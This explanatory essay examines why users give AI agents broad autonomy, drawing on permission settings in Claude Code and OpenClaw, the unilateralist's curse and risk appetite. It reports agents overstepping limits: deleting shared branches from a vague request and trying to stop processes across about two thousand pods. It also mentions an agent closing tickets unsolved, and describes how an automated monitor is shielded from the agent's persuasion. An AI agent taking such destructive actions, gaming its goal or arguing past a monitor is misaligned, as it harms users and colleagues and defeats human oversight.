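# Why some users give AI agents sweeping autonomy: misjudged risk or a greater appetite for it

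## How users decide how much an AI agent may do alone

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act. Besides returning text like a chatbot, it can run code, delete files, send messages or make payments, often over a long series of steps that nobody has specified for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that combine a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software that calls and executes external tools.

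Users control an agent mostly through the ordinary software around the model. When the model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a folder, this software runs it, refuses it, or shows the user a permission prompt, which asks them to approve or refuse that one action. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes in its documentation that the software enforces these rules, not the model. Writing "be careful with my files" may change what the model attempts, but it doesn't change which actions the software allows.

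A user's granted autonomy is what the user allows an agent to do without asking first, and it varies widely. Some users read every command, while others leave an agent running for hours with access to their files, accounts and money. The permissive users may have underestimated a risk that everyone would judge alike if informed. Or they may see the risk clearly and still grant more autonomy because they accept more risk, gain more from the agent, bear less of the loss or, in some cases, want the harm.

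No single setting is right for every user, so people who choose different settings have not necessarily made a mistake. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number.

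### From approving each action to switching checks off

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, offers the whole range of settings in one product. It works on the user's own files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the user's account can do. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets it edit, move or delete files in the project folder without asking.

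Users can also approve a kind of action in advance with a standing allow-rule. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests covers one routine task, but a rule that lets it run any command starting with "python" covers nearly everything, because a Python program can itself delete files or send data elsewhere. A user who wrote the broader rule to save a few clicks may not have noticed how much it allows.

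Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an automated check reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. In the version described in March 2026, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. It read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent could not persuade it to approve something it should block. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block that because the request was vague, the deletion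 was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

The most permissive setting, bypassPermissions, removes both the prompts and the automated check. A few safeguards remain, such as a prompt before the agent deletes the user's home directory, though another option turns off that prompt too. Anthropic advises people to use bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off software environment) without internet access. The first time someone starts an interactive session with this setting, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once they accept, the dialog doesn't appear again. So most people who bypass the checks have probably seen a warning at least once,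 but they may not have read or believed it.

In some products, the company partly decides how much the agent may do alone. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and users could not turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went through on the software's own judgement, as when it created an email draft.

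### OpenClaw

OpenClaw leaves far more to the user. This open-source personal agent, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on people's own machines and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. According to Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, the user picks a language model and states a goal, such as booking a flight that fits the calendar, and the agent breaks the goal into steps and carries them out, keeping a memory of earlier conversations. Version 2.0, released in September 2026, changed installation, memory and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

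The access users give OpenClaw can be close to total. Its developers say the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, with access to the user's messaging channels, write to anyone. Users can also let it make payments. Trend Micro compares this with ChatGPT Agent, which typically asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email and blocks bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw doesn't require such confirmation. Trend Micro judges it unsuitable for casual use. The company sells protection against such risks, but its description of OpenClaw matches what the developers publish.

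Those developers do provide stricter settings. OpenClaw lists five for commands on the user's machine:

- "deny" blocks all commands.
- "allowlist" runs only the commands that the user has approved in advance.
- "ask" adds a permission prompt for anything not on that list.
- "auto" sends unlisted commands to an automated reviewer, which can pass doubtful ones to a person.
- "full" runs everything without a prompt.

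OpenClaw's default for a single trusted user is "full". Its security guide calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX meaning user experience), and also advises people to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it as they gain confidence. A user who follows this advice has to change the default first. The developers introduced the automated reviewer in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. They made it optional and left the default unchanged, arguing that the product should protect people without taking away their choice.

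Running an agent with no approvals is commonly nicknamed "YOLO", for "you only live once". OpenClaw's developers say people do it because approval prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users turn them off within minutes to let work continue. The developers give no figures, so this is an impression, though they hear from many users. If they are right, users grant autonomy partly to avoid interruptions, and any explanation of their choice has to include that benefit.

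### How widely users differ

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) gives the best figures on users' actual settings. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

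These users all had the same product, documentation and warnings, so differences between products cannot explain why some gave the agent more autonomy than others. Half had written no allow-rule, and 38% had never bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again."

These figures are less precise than they look, however. The 62% counts someone who once let a harmless command run unchecked the same as someone who switches off every check each morning. The 25% is a share of sessions, so one heavy user can count as much as dozens of occasional ones, and it presumably includes sessions inside containers, where Anthropic considers bypassing acceptable. For allow-rules, Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules so broad that they amount to the same thing, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are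 shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote rules allowed almost any command; otherwise, about a quarter of all users did.

A strict setting also doesn't guarantee strict oversight. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was changing the default. Until then, most of these users had started in Manual mode, and anyone who bypassed the checks had taken a step to turn them off. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and later versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. A user in auto mode today may have considered the choice carefully or may never have opened the settings. The same uncertainty applies to OpenClaw users who run commands without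 prompts.

### A rule for the decision

To keep the possible causes apart it helps to write the choice down as a rule. A user grants an agent autonomy when

**benefit > (weight on risk) × (estimated probability of serious failure) × (loss the user counts)**

The benefit is what the user gains by not having to approve actions, such as time and the relief of not being interrupted. The weight on risk reflects the user's risk appetite, which is how much correctly understood risk they accept for a given benefit. At a weight of 1, a 1% chance of losing $5,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $50, and a higher weight means a smaller appetite. The estimated probability is what the user believes, and the gap between that belief and the true risk is the user's estimation error. The last term is the loss *the user counts* because a user may leave out external loss, which is damage that falls on other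 people. For a user who intends harm, the damage counts as a benefit.

The rule is a way to sort users' reasons for granting autonomy, and it works even though hardly anyone does this arithmetic before clicking a button. Users can also apply it to each kind of task separately, since letting an agent run tests has different benefits and risks from letting it make payments.

The rule simplifies the standard theory of risk aversion, in which an extra dollar matters less the more a person has. A large loss therefore hurts disproportionately, and the weight on risk depends on how much the person can afford to lose. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption. For someone with $20,000, a 1% chance of losing $5,000 is then about as bad as losing $57 for certain, which gives a weight of roughly 1.15. For someone with $6,000, the same gamble is as bad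 as losing about $107, and the weight is above 2. A single fixed weight leaves out this dependence on wealth, but it is accurate enough to distinguish a difference in risk appetite from a mistake about the odds.

For example, a user might gain $100 a month from letting an agent act alone. The true chance of a serious failure is 1% a month, and the failure would cost $5,000. The user knows both figures, and the weight is 1. The weighted loss is 1 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 a month, which is less than the benefit, so the user grants autonomy and, on these assumptions, is right to. The user would decide against it if the estimated probability rose above 2%, the weight rose above 2, the counted loss passed $10,000, or the benefit fell below $50.

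Now give the same agent, with the same true risk, to more cautious people whose weight is 3.

| User | Benefit | Weight | Estimated chance | Loss counted | Weighted loss | Grants autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $100 | 1 | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Cautious and well informed | $100 | 3 | 1% | $5,000 | $150 | No |
| Cautious, underestimates the risk | $100 | 3 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $75 | Yes |
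| Cautious, gains more | $200 | 3 | 1% | $5,000 | $150 | Yes |
| Cautious, ignores $2,000 that falls on others | $100 | 3 | 1% | $3,000 | $90 | Yes |

Four of the five users end up with the same setting. Only the one who put the chance at 0.5% has made a mistake by their own standards, and would withdraw the permission on learning the true figure. The base-case user and the one with the larger benefit would keep it, and nobody else has an obvious complaint. The user who leaves out $2,000 of other people's losses would also keep it, because they already know the odds, but the people who stand to lose that money have a complaint. Users can therefore choose the same sweeping autonomy because they misjudge the risk, or because they apply a different weight, expect a different benefit or count different losses.

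The remaining questions are which of these causes accounts for most of the sweeping autonomy users grant and what response each calls for. Better information can change the mind of a user who has misjudged the risk, but not of one who has understood and accepted it.

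## Estimation error among users who want the same thing: the unilateralist's curse

Suppose a group of users would all gain the same from letting an AI agent act alone, would lose the same if it failed, and give risk the same weight. They disagree only about the odds. Economists call this a common-value choice because its true worth is the same for everyone, whereas the worth of a private-value choice differs from person to person. If some of these users grant the agent sweeping autonomy and others refuse, at least one of them has misjudged the odds.

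Even if people are too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic, such errors don't cancel out when one person's decision is enough. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how, when any one of many well-meaning actors can act for all, the most over-optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin released his, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

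### The model

In the model, N actors each decide whether to take the same action, which has a true value for the whole group, V*, that may be positive or negative. The group gets V* if one or more actors go ahead and nothing if nobody does. The actors don't know V*, so each relies on an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an actor goes ahead only if their error is larger than −V*, which has probability 1 − F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. So the probability that at least one of them acts is

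**1 − F(−V\*)^N**

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. With four actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841⁴, or 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round to "passing 50%". With five, it is 57.8%.

| Actors able to act | Chance that at least one acts if V* = −1 | Chance that at least one acts if V* = −2 |
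|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

Suppose four colleagues share a database, and any of them can let an AI agent work on it without approval. This would save the team $100 a month, but there is a 3% chance each month of a serious failure that would cost $5,000. The expected loss is therefore $150 a month, which leaves the team $50 worse off on average. All four know the benefit and the cost, and all would refuse permission if they put the chance of failure above 2%. But they have to guess that chance, and their guesses vary around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each colleague then has about a 16% chance of guessing below 2% and granting permission. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of them will do so, even though nobody is reckless and the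 average guess is right.

The most optimistic of four estimates lies, on average, about one standard deviation above the truth, and the most optimistic of 20 lies nearly two above it. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under that theorem, a larger group has better collective judgement, provided its members are right more often than not and err independently. But the most extreme judgement gets worse as the group grows, and when any member can act alone, that judgement determines whether someone acts.

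The curse only pushes towards action. If V* were +1, five actors would miss the opportunity only if all five were too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. If errors have a maximum size and the action's harm exceeds it, nobody will go ahead, however large the group. The problem is milder when the group can reverse the action, though people still waste effort on undoing the mistake, and the harm may happen before anyone notices.

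### Whether agent users fit the model

The formula rests on four premises:

- The actors share a goal.
- Any one of them can impose the outcome on all.
- Each acts on their own estimate alone.
- Their errors are independent.

Agent users meet these premises in some settings and not in others.

Shared goals are plausible for colleagues who work on one codebase and would all suffer if an agent wrecked it, but much less so for strangers on their own computers. A programmer with good backups and an accountant with none can give the same agent different permissions, and both can be right. Their choice is closer to a private-value one, so we can't infer error from the difference between their settings.

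In the original model of the curse, everyone acts for the common good and only their estimates differ. Bostrom and colleagues leave self-interested actors to a footnote. Popular accounts sometimes drop the premise of a shared goal. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* lists different moral judgements and "different risk tolerances" among the reasons actors disagree. In one of its hypothetical cases, four AI developers all put the chance that a new system kills everyone at 0.1%, and one of them deploys it anyway because its staff give less weight to the loss of future generations. That would be unilateral and possibly terrible, but the developer hasn't misjudged the odds, and a better estimate would not stop it.

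The unilateralist's curse requires that one actor can impose the outcome on everyone, which probably rules out most everyday uses of agents. If an agent deletes its own user's holiday photos, the user may have made an error, but the curse doesn't apply. Among 100 people who each face such a choice with V* = −1, about 16 will wrongly grant the permission, and each will bear their own loss. Adding another thousand users wouldn't increase the risk to any of the original 100.

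On shared systems, though, a single permissive session can destroy other people's work, however careful they are. Anthropic grades the harm that Claude Code can do on a scale from 0, a reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, to 10, irreversible damage to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. The company also describes an incident of its own, in which an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units in which software runs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Without that check or a watchful user, all that work could have been lost.

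Even harm to other people doesn't always fit the formula, because the model counts the damage only once. That works for a trade secret, which nobody can make secret again after the first leak, but not for customers' personal data if each permissive user puts a different batch at risk. The total loss then grows with the number of users who grant the permission, and the most optimistic of them matters no more than the rest.

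Other people may also catch the mistake before it does damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions often limit the curse. He imagines a researcher whose computer screening identifies a promising malaria drug but also warns of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. Similarly, a programmer who lets an agent write code freely imposes fairly little risk on colleagues who will review the code before using it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three. A personal agent that can send messages and make payments seems closer to the cases that worry him, since nobody reviews a payment after the agent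 has made it.

Not every user acts on their own estimate alone. Anthropic says users can set Claude Code's starting permission mode for a single session or as the default for a machine, a project or a whole organisation. Administrators can also fix one default for everyone. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. When one administrator chooses for everybody, N falls to 1, and the chance of wrongly granting a permission with V* = −1 drops back to 15.9%, although the mistake then applies to the whole organisation.

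Estimation error can also lead an organisation to give agents less autonomy than its members would want if they knew the truth. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the model also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Suppose that five departments must all agree before staff may use an agent without approvals, and that the true value of doing so is +1. The chance that at least one department wrongly refuses is 57.8%, the same figure as before.

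### Errors that users share

The remaining premise is that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for people choosing settings for the same product. They read the same reviews, see the same demonstrations and hear about the same accidents. Many use the same underlying model, and some presumably ask it how risky a command is. Users who get their estimates from the same source tend to make similar errors.

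*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about majorities. If most people in a population take their opinions from a single guru, anyone who acts against that guru's opinion looks like a lone unilateralist, even if the rest of the population follow many different gurus who all agree that the first one is wrong. So a user who departs from common practice isn't necessarily the mistaken optimist. If everyone else copied their settings from the same guide, that user may have the only independent estimate in the group.

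Shared errors weaken the curse. With five actors and V* = −1, as before, at least one acts 57.8% of the time if their errors are independent. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source common to all five, the figure falls to about 41%. If they share the whole error, it is 15.9%, the same as for one person, because five identical estimates give only one chance to be wrong. The drawback is that when the shared estimate is wrongly positive, all five grant the permission.

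The errors considered so far were as likely to be too high as too low, whether they varied from user to user or were shared. Bias pushes every user's estimate in the same direction, as when a company's marketing makes all its users somewhat too confident. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the same paper, say that optimism bias raises the risk of harmful action but is "unrelated to the curse". The distinction makes sense because a bias can mislead even a single actor, while the curse needs many. If V* is −1 and bias raises every estimate by 1, a single actor goes ahead half the time. With five actors whose noise is independent, at least one goes ahead 96.9% of the time. A bias towards caution could offset the curse in a small group, but as long as large errors remain possible, a big enough group would still contain someone hopeful enough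 to act.

Noise and bias also produce different patterns of behaviour. When a permission is not worth granting, symmetrical noise can mislead only a minority of users at any one moment, whereas a strong bias can mislead nearly all of them. Noise could still explain why 62% of Claude Code users had waived permission checks at least once, because a user who weighs the question afresh on five occasions, with a new error each time, has the same 57.8% chance of at least one mistake as five separate people. Many of the 62% may also have made no mistake at all. The curse can explain how one careless setting ruins something that many people share, but not why half or more of a population would choose permissive settings at the same moment. That would require either a bias or benefits that exceed the risk.

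### The winner's curse and bid shading

Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auction theory, where the equivalent problem is the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, each estimates how much oil there is, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Cohen and Li (2026) explain in *Cursed Rationalizability* that a bidder wins only if its bid exceeds every other bid, which suggests that its estimate was the highest and therefore probably too high. Bidders who overlook this pay more than the field is worth. Actors in the unilateralist's curse make the same mistake, although they want what is best for the group rather than their own profit.

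Economists call the remedy bid shading. A rational bidder considers what the item would be worth if their bid turned out to be the winning one, and lowers the bid accordingly. Similarly, a unilateral actor can ask what the action would be worth if theirs were the most optimistic estimate in the group. The actor doesn't know whether it is, but should choose as if everyone else had decided against the action, because if someone else is going to act anyway, the actor's own choice makes no difference.

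Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this calls for. They assume that the true values of such actions and each actor's errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Suppose four actors are each considering a harmful action with V* = −1. If the threshold for acting rises from 0 to 1, an actor goes ahead only if their error exceeds 2, and the chance that at least one of the four acts falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The higher threshold also makes the group miss some good opportunities. If V* is +1, the chance that nobody acts rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

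The four colleagues with the shared database could use the same rule if permissions of this kind are equally likely to bring a net benefit or a net loss, typically of about $50 a month. Each should then let the agent work alone only if they estimate the chance of failure at below 1%, rather than 2%. They could do this without meeting or learning anything new about the agent, but they would need to know how large their errors tend to be, that those errors are independent, how many people could grant the permission, and that the others are using the same rule.

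### Whether rational users would be cursed at all

If bid shading works, the curse arises only when many well-meaning people are free to act and take their own estimates at face value. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, from the online forum LessWrong, uses this point to object to the way people usually discuss the curse. It accepts the original model's mathematics but argues that rational actors would not follow the model's rule of acting whenever their own estimate is favourable.

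The essay considers a group of scientists who could publish a paper that might help defend against a biological weapon or help someone build one. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad overall, and all the scientists want the right outcome. Each studies the question and forms an overall impression, a private signal that is independent of the others and right 75% of the time. The paper comes out if any one of them writes it.

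Suppose that all the scientists follow their signals. A scientist with a favourable signal can reason that their choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper, which would mean that everyone else had an unfavourable signal. With three scientists, that means two unfavourable signals against one favourable, and the chance that publication is good falls from 75% to 25%. With 15 scientists, it is less than one in a million. The scientist should therefore stay silent, even without hearing from the others. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody would gain by departing alone, so everyone following their own signal is not an equilibrium.

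Complete silence isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone stays silent whatever their signal, a scientist with a favourable signal learns nothing from the others' silence and should write the paper. In the essay's solution, scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals write only some of the time. The others' silence is then some evidence against writing, but not enough to outweigh a favourable signal completely. In a group of 15, a scientist with a favourable signal should write the paper about 15% of the time.

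The 2013 version of the original paper contains the same idea in a footnote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine actors who see a green light that is right 75% of the time. The group does better if each actor follows the light only sometimes, and less often as the group grows. So they knew that rational actors would behave differently, and the objection applies mostly to how others have retold their argument.

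For a group of 15 scientists, the essay's equations give a 98.7% chance that a harmful paper is published if everyone follows their own signal. If they are rational and follow the equilibrium strategy, the chance falls to about 43%, but they also wrongly hold back a good paper about 18% of the time. As the group grows, these rates settle at about 42% and 19%, whereas naive actors become practically certain to publish a harmful paper. The essay calls the rational actors "still rather lousy" and adds that a majority vote would do far better.

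The essay borrows its main result from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a theoretical study of juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, much as any one scientist can publish alone. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when jurors reason strategically, the unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, although people often assume it protects the innocent. A larger jury may even convict an innocent defendant more often. Jurors have a reason to distrust their own doubts if they know their vote matters only when everyone else has voted to convict.

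### How people reason in practice

The objection therefore matters for agent users only if they reason in roughly this way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people generally can, because their ability to calculate is limited and the value of a real decision can seldom be expressed as a single number. Most of the experimental evidence supports their doubt.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, ran a voting experiment in which participants should have considered what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Between 50% and 80% of them failed to choose the best option, depending on the feedback they received. An earlier version of the study, Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, reports that the mistake persisted even with experience or hints about when their vote would matter. Participants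 mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, reports that people did substantially better when they could see the other votes before casting their own. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments that document this kind of failure.

Similarly, Cohen and Li report that the winner's curse in laboratory auctions persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one experiment they cite, construction managers who bid for real contracts in their work did no better than students. Perhaps the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but did not apply them elsewhere. The experimenters expected the curse to be strongest in young markets and in those where participants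 come and go too quickly to learn.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites some evidence on the other side: a jury experiment in which individuals did respond to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, and a study of US federal auctions in which companies bid quite rationally. But companies that regularly bid large sums can hire specialists and see afterwards what they won, so they seem a poor guide to how someone decides whether to dismiss a permission prompt. Agent users are more like the newcomers in a young market. The products are new, and serious failures are presumably rare, so a user who takes too much risk may not find out for months.

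Even a user who understood the argument would struggle to apply it, because the right amount of caution depends on how many other people could grant the same permission. The threshold nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four. Someone who lets an agent change a shared project may know only roughly how many colleagues have similar access, and even less about whether they have considered doing the same. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown number of actors and overlapping information would require a far more complicated model.

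Looking at colleagues' settings would help a user judge the risk, just as seeing the other votes helped participants in the experiments, but only if the colleagues had chosen those settings. If most of a team use a product's strict default because they have never opened the menu, the one permissive member can't learn anything about the risk from their settings.

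## Real differences in risk appetite, stakes and intent

Even colleagues who chose their settings carefully can be a poor guide, because they may have more to gain from an agent, or less to lose, than the user who copies them. Users who all know the true risk can still disagree about what to allow, because they may differ in how much they benefit, how much they could lose themselves, how much weight they give to risk, or how much they count losses that fall on others. Only the weight on risk is appetite in the strict sense, but an outsider who sees a permissive setting could attribute it to boldness whichever of the four is the cause.

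### What the user stands to gain and lose

Giving an agent more autonomy mostly saves time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 economic theory of delegation. Anyone who delegates a task spends effort checking the work and bears the harm from mistakes that checking doesn't prevent. Letting an AI agent do more without approval reduces the effort of checking, but more actions can go wrong.

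How much a user saves depends on their work. A consultant who earns $100 an hour and spends an hour a month on permission prompts would save $100 a month. Someone with the same rate who spends 15 minutes a month would save $25. The consultant's saving matches the running example, where the expected loss is $50 a month. At a weight of 1, the consultant should grant the permission and the other user should refuse it.

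If backups cut the cost of a failure from $5,000 to $500, the expected loss falls to $5 a month, which a cautious user with a weight of 3 counts as $15. That user should grant the permission for a benefit of $25. A bolder user without backups should refuse it, so the more cautious user is the more permissive of the two.

The actual chance of failure can also differ between users, because some tasks are harder to describe than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' requests without solving them. This kind of failure is less likely for a user whose goals are easy to write down, so two users who estimate the risk differently may both be right.

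### Weight on risk

A user who gives losses a weight of 3 counts the running example's expected loss of $50 as $150, and so declines when the gain is $100. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an everyday example of the same difference. Nate and Kate are each choosing between a popular restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one where they are sure of a table. Both value the popular restaurant more than twice as much as the other, and both put the chance of getting in at 50%. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the safe table. They have the same beliefs and the same preferences between restaurants, but Kate cares more about avoiding the bad outcome.

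Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish this wish to avoid the worst from two other attitudes to risk. Some people dislike gambles whose odds they don't know. They might refuse to let an agent act alone because nobody can say how often it fails, even if their best guess is low. Others think that very small probabilities should not affect a decision. A user who ignores any risk below 2% would grant the permission in the running example however large the loss, even knowing that the chance of it is 1%. They would behave the same way as someone who believed the agent never failed.

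A person's weight can also change with the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which Binswanger offered lotteries to farmers in India, some with prizes larger than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more risk averse as the stakes rose. The same user might therefore have a weight close to 1 for an agent that tidies a downloads folder and a much higher weight for an agent with access to a bank account.

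Some theorists would call Kate's choice a mistake. According to expected utility theory, a rational person picks the option whose possible outcomes they value most on average, weighted by probability. Kate values the popular restaurant more than twice as much as the other, so a 50% chance of it should be worth more to her than the safe table. One argument for the theory is that people who follow it do better in the long run.

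The running example partly supports that argument. A user with a weight of 3 turns down a permission worth a net $50 a month on average, or $3,000 over five years. The chance of at least one failure in that time is 45%, but the total benefit of $6,000 would more than cover one failure. The user would end up worse off only if there were two or more failures, and the chance of that is 12%. So a cautious user might reasonably worry less about small risks that they take many times. The argument is weaker if they couldn't afford to lose $5,000 in the first month, or if a failure would destroy something that money can't replace.

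Most people don't follow expected utility theory, and Clatterbuck and colleagues treat a range of attitudes to risk as reasonable. Even on the stricter view that people should follow the theory, the criticism applies to Kate's caution and not to Nate's boldness. A user who accepts a well-understood risk at a weight of 1 has made no mistake on either view.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose the user bears the whole $5,000 loss and the same failure would also cost other people $15,000. The total expected loss is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 a month, which is twice the benefit. A user who counts only their own expected loss of $50 still grants the permission, gaining $50 a month on average while other people lose $150.

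This user doesn't have to be entirely selfish to go ahead. If they count each dollar of other people's losses as 20 cents, they count a total loss of $50 + 0.2 × $150 = $80 and still go ahead. They would stop only if they counted each dollar of other people's losses as more than a third of a dollar.

Caring about others includes caring about their attitude to risk. If the external loss is $3,000 instead of $15,000, a user with a weight of 1 who counts it in full arrives at $80 a month and grants the permission. But if the people who might lose the $3,000 have a weight of 3, the risk is as bad for them as a certain loss of $90. Adding the user's own $50 gives $140, which is more than the benefit. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that anyone deciding for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still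 reasonable. Few users are likely to consider this when they choose a setting.

The person who needs a remedy for an agent's actions is often not the person who gave it permission to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties in 30 of the items in its collection, and those people were rarely notified or able to challenge what the agent had done.

Giving users more control over agents doesn't solve this problem. *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses an economic model to compare letting users decide whether agents may operate their accounts with letting online platforms decide. User control encourages investment in agents, but without liability rules or something similar, it generally leaves too little incentive to reduce safety, privacy and third-party risks. Whoever takes a precaution gets only part of the benefit. In the running example with $15,000 of external loss,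 a precaution that halved the chance of failure would save the user $25 a month and other people $75. If it took $60 worth of the user's time each month, it would be worthwhile overall but not for the user.

### Common and private values

The boldest user is more likely to be mistaken when the value at stake is common to all users than when it is private to each. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) illustrates private value with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. The dinner's value to one bidder doesn't depend on what others would pay, so the highest bidder may simply like the celebrity most. The paper illustrates common value with a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. A dealer who bids far more than the rest has probably overestimated the diamond's value.

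The boldest user would probably be mistaken if granting autonomy were like buying the diamond. If it were like buying the dinner, that user would just have the most to gain, the least to lose or the largest risk appetite.

A large enough population will contain someone very permissive even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 100 users all know that the chance of failure is 1% and that a failure would lose them $5,000, and all have a weight of 3. Each will grant the permission only if it is worth more than $150 a month to them. If their benefits are normally distributed with a mean of $90 and a standard deviation of $30, each has a 2.3% chance of gaining that much. The chance that at least one of them grants the permission is 90%, the same as the curse's formula gave for 100 well-meaning actors when V* was −2. In the curse, whoever goes ahead has made a large error, but here they have judged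 their own interests correctly, so one extremely permissive user doesn't prove that the curse is at work.

Differences in appetite have the same effect. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), who gave people ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the conditions, 56–81% of participants were risk averse, 13–29% were neutral, and 6–15% were risk loving, meaning they switched earlier. If 6% of agent users were risk loving, a random group of 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This is only a rough guide, because a person's measured attitude to risk often changes with the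 method and the situation.

Most real choices mix both kinds of value. A house buyer cares about the floor plan, which is a matter of taste, and about the resale price, which would be the same for any owner. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 1999) shows that when an auction mixes the two, a bidder with a moderate private value who is too optimistic about the common value can outbid a rival with a higher private value and a more realistic estimate.

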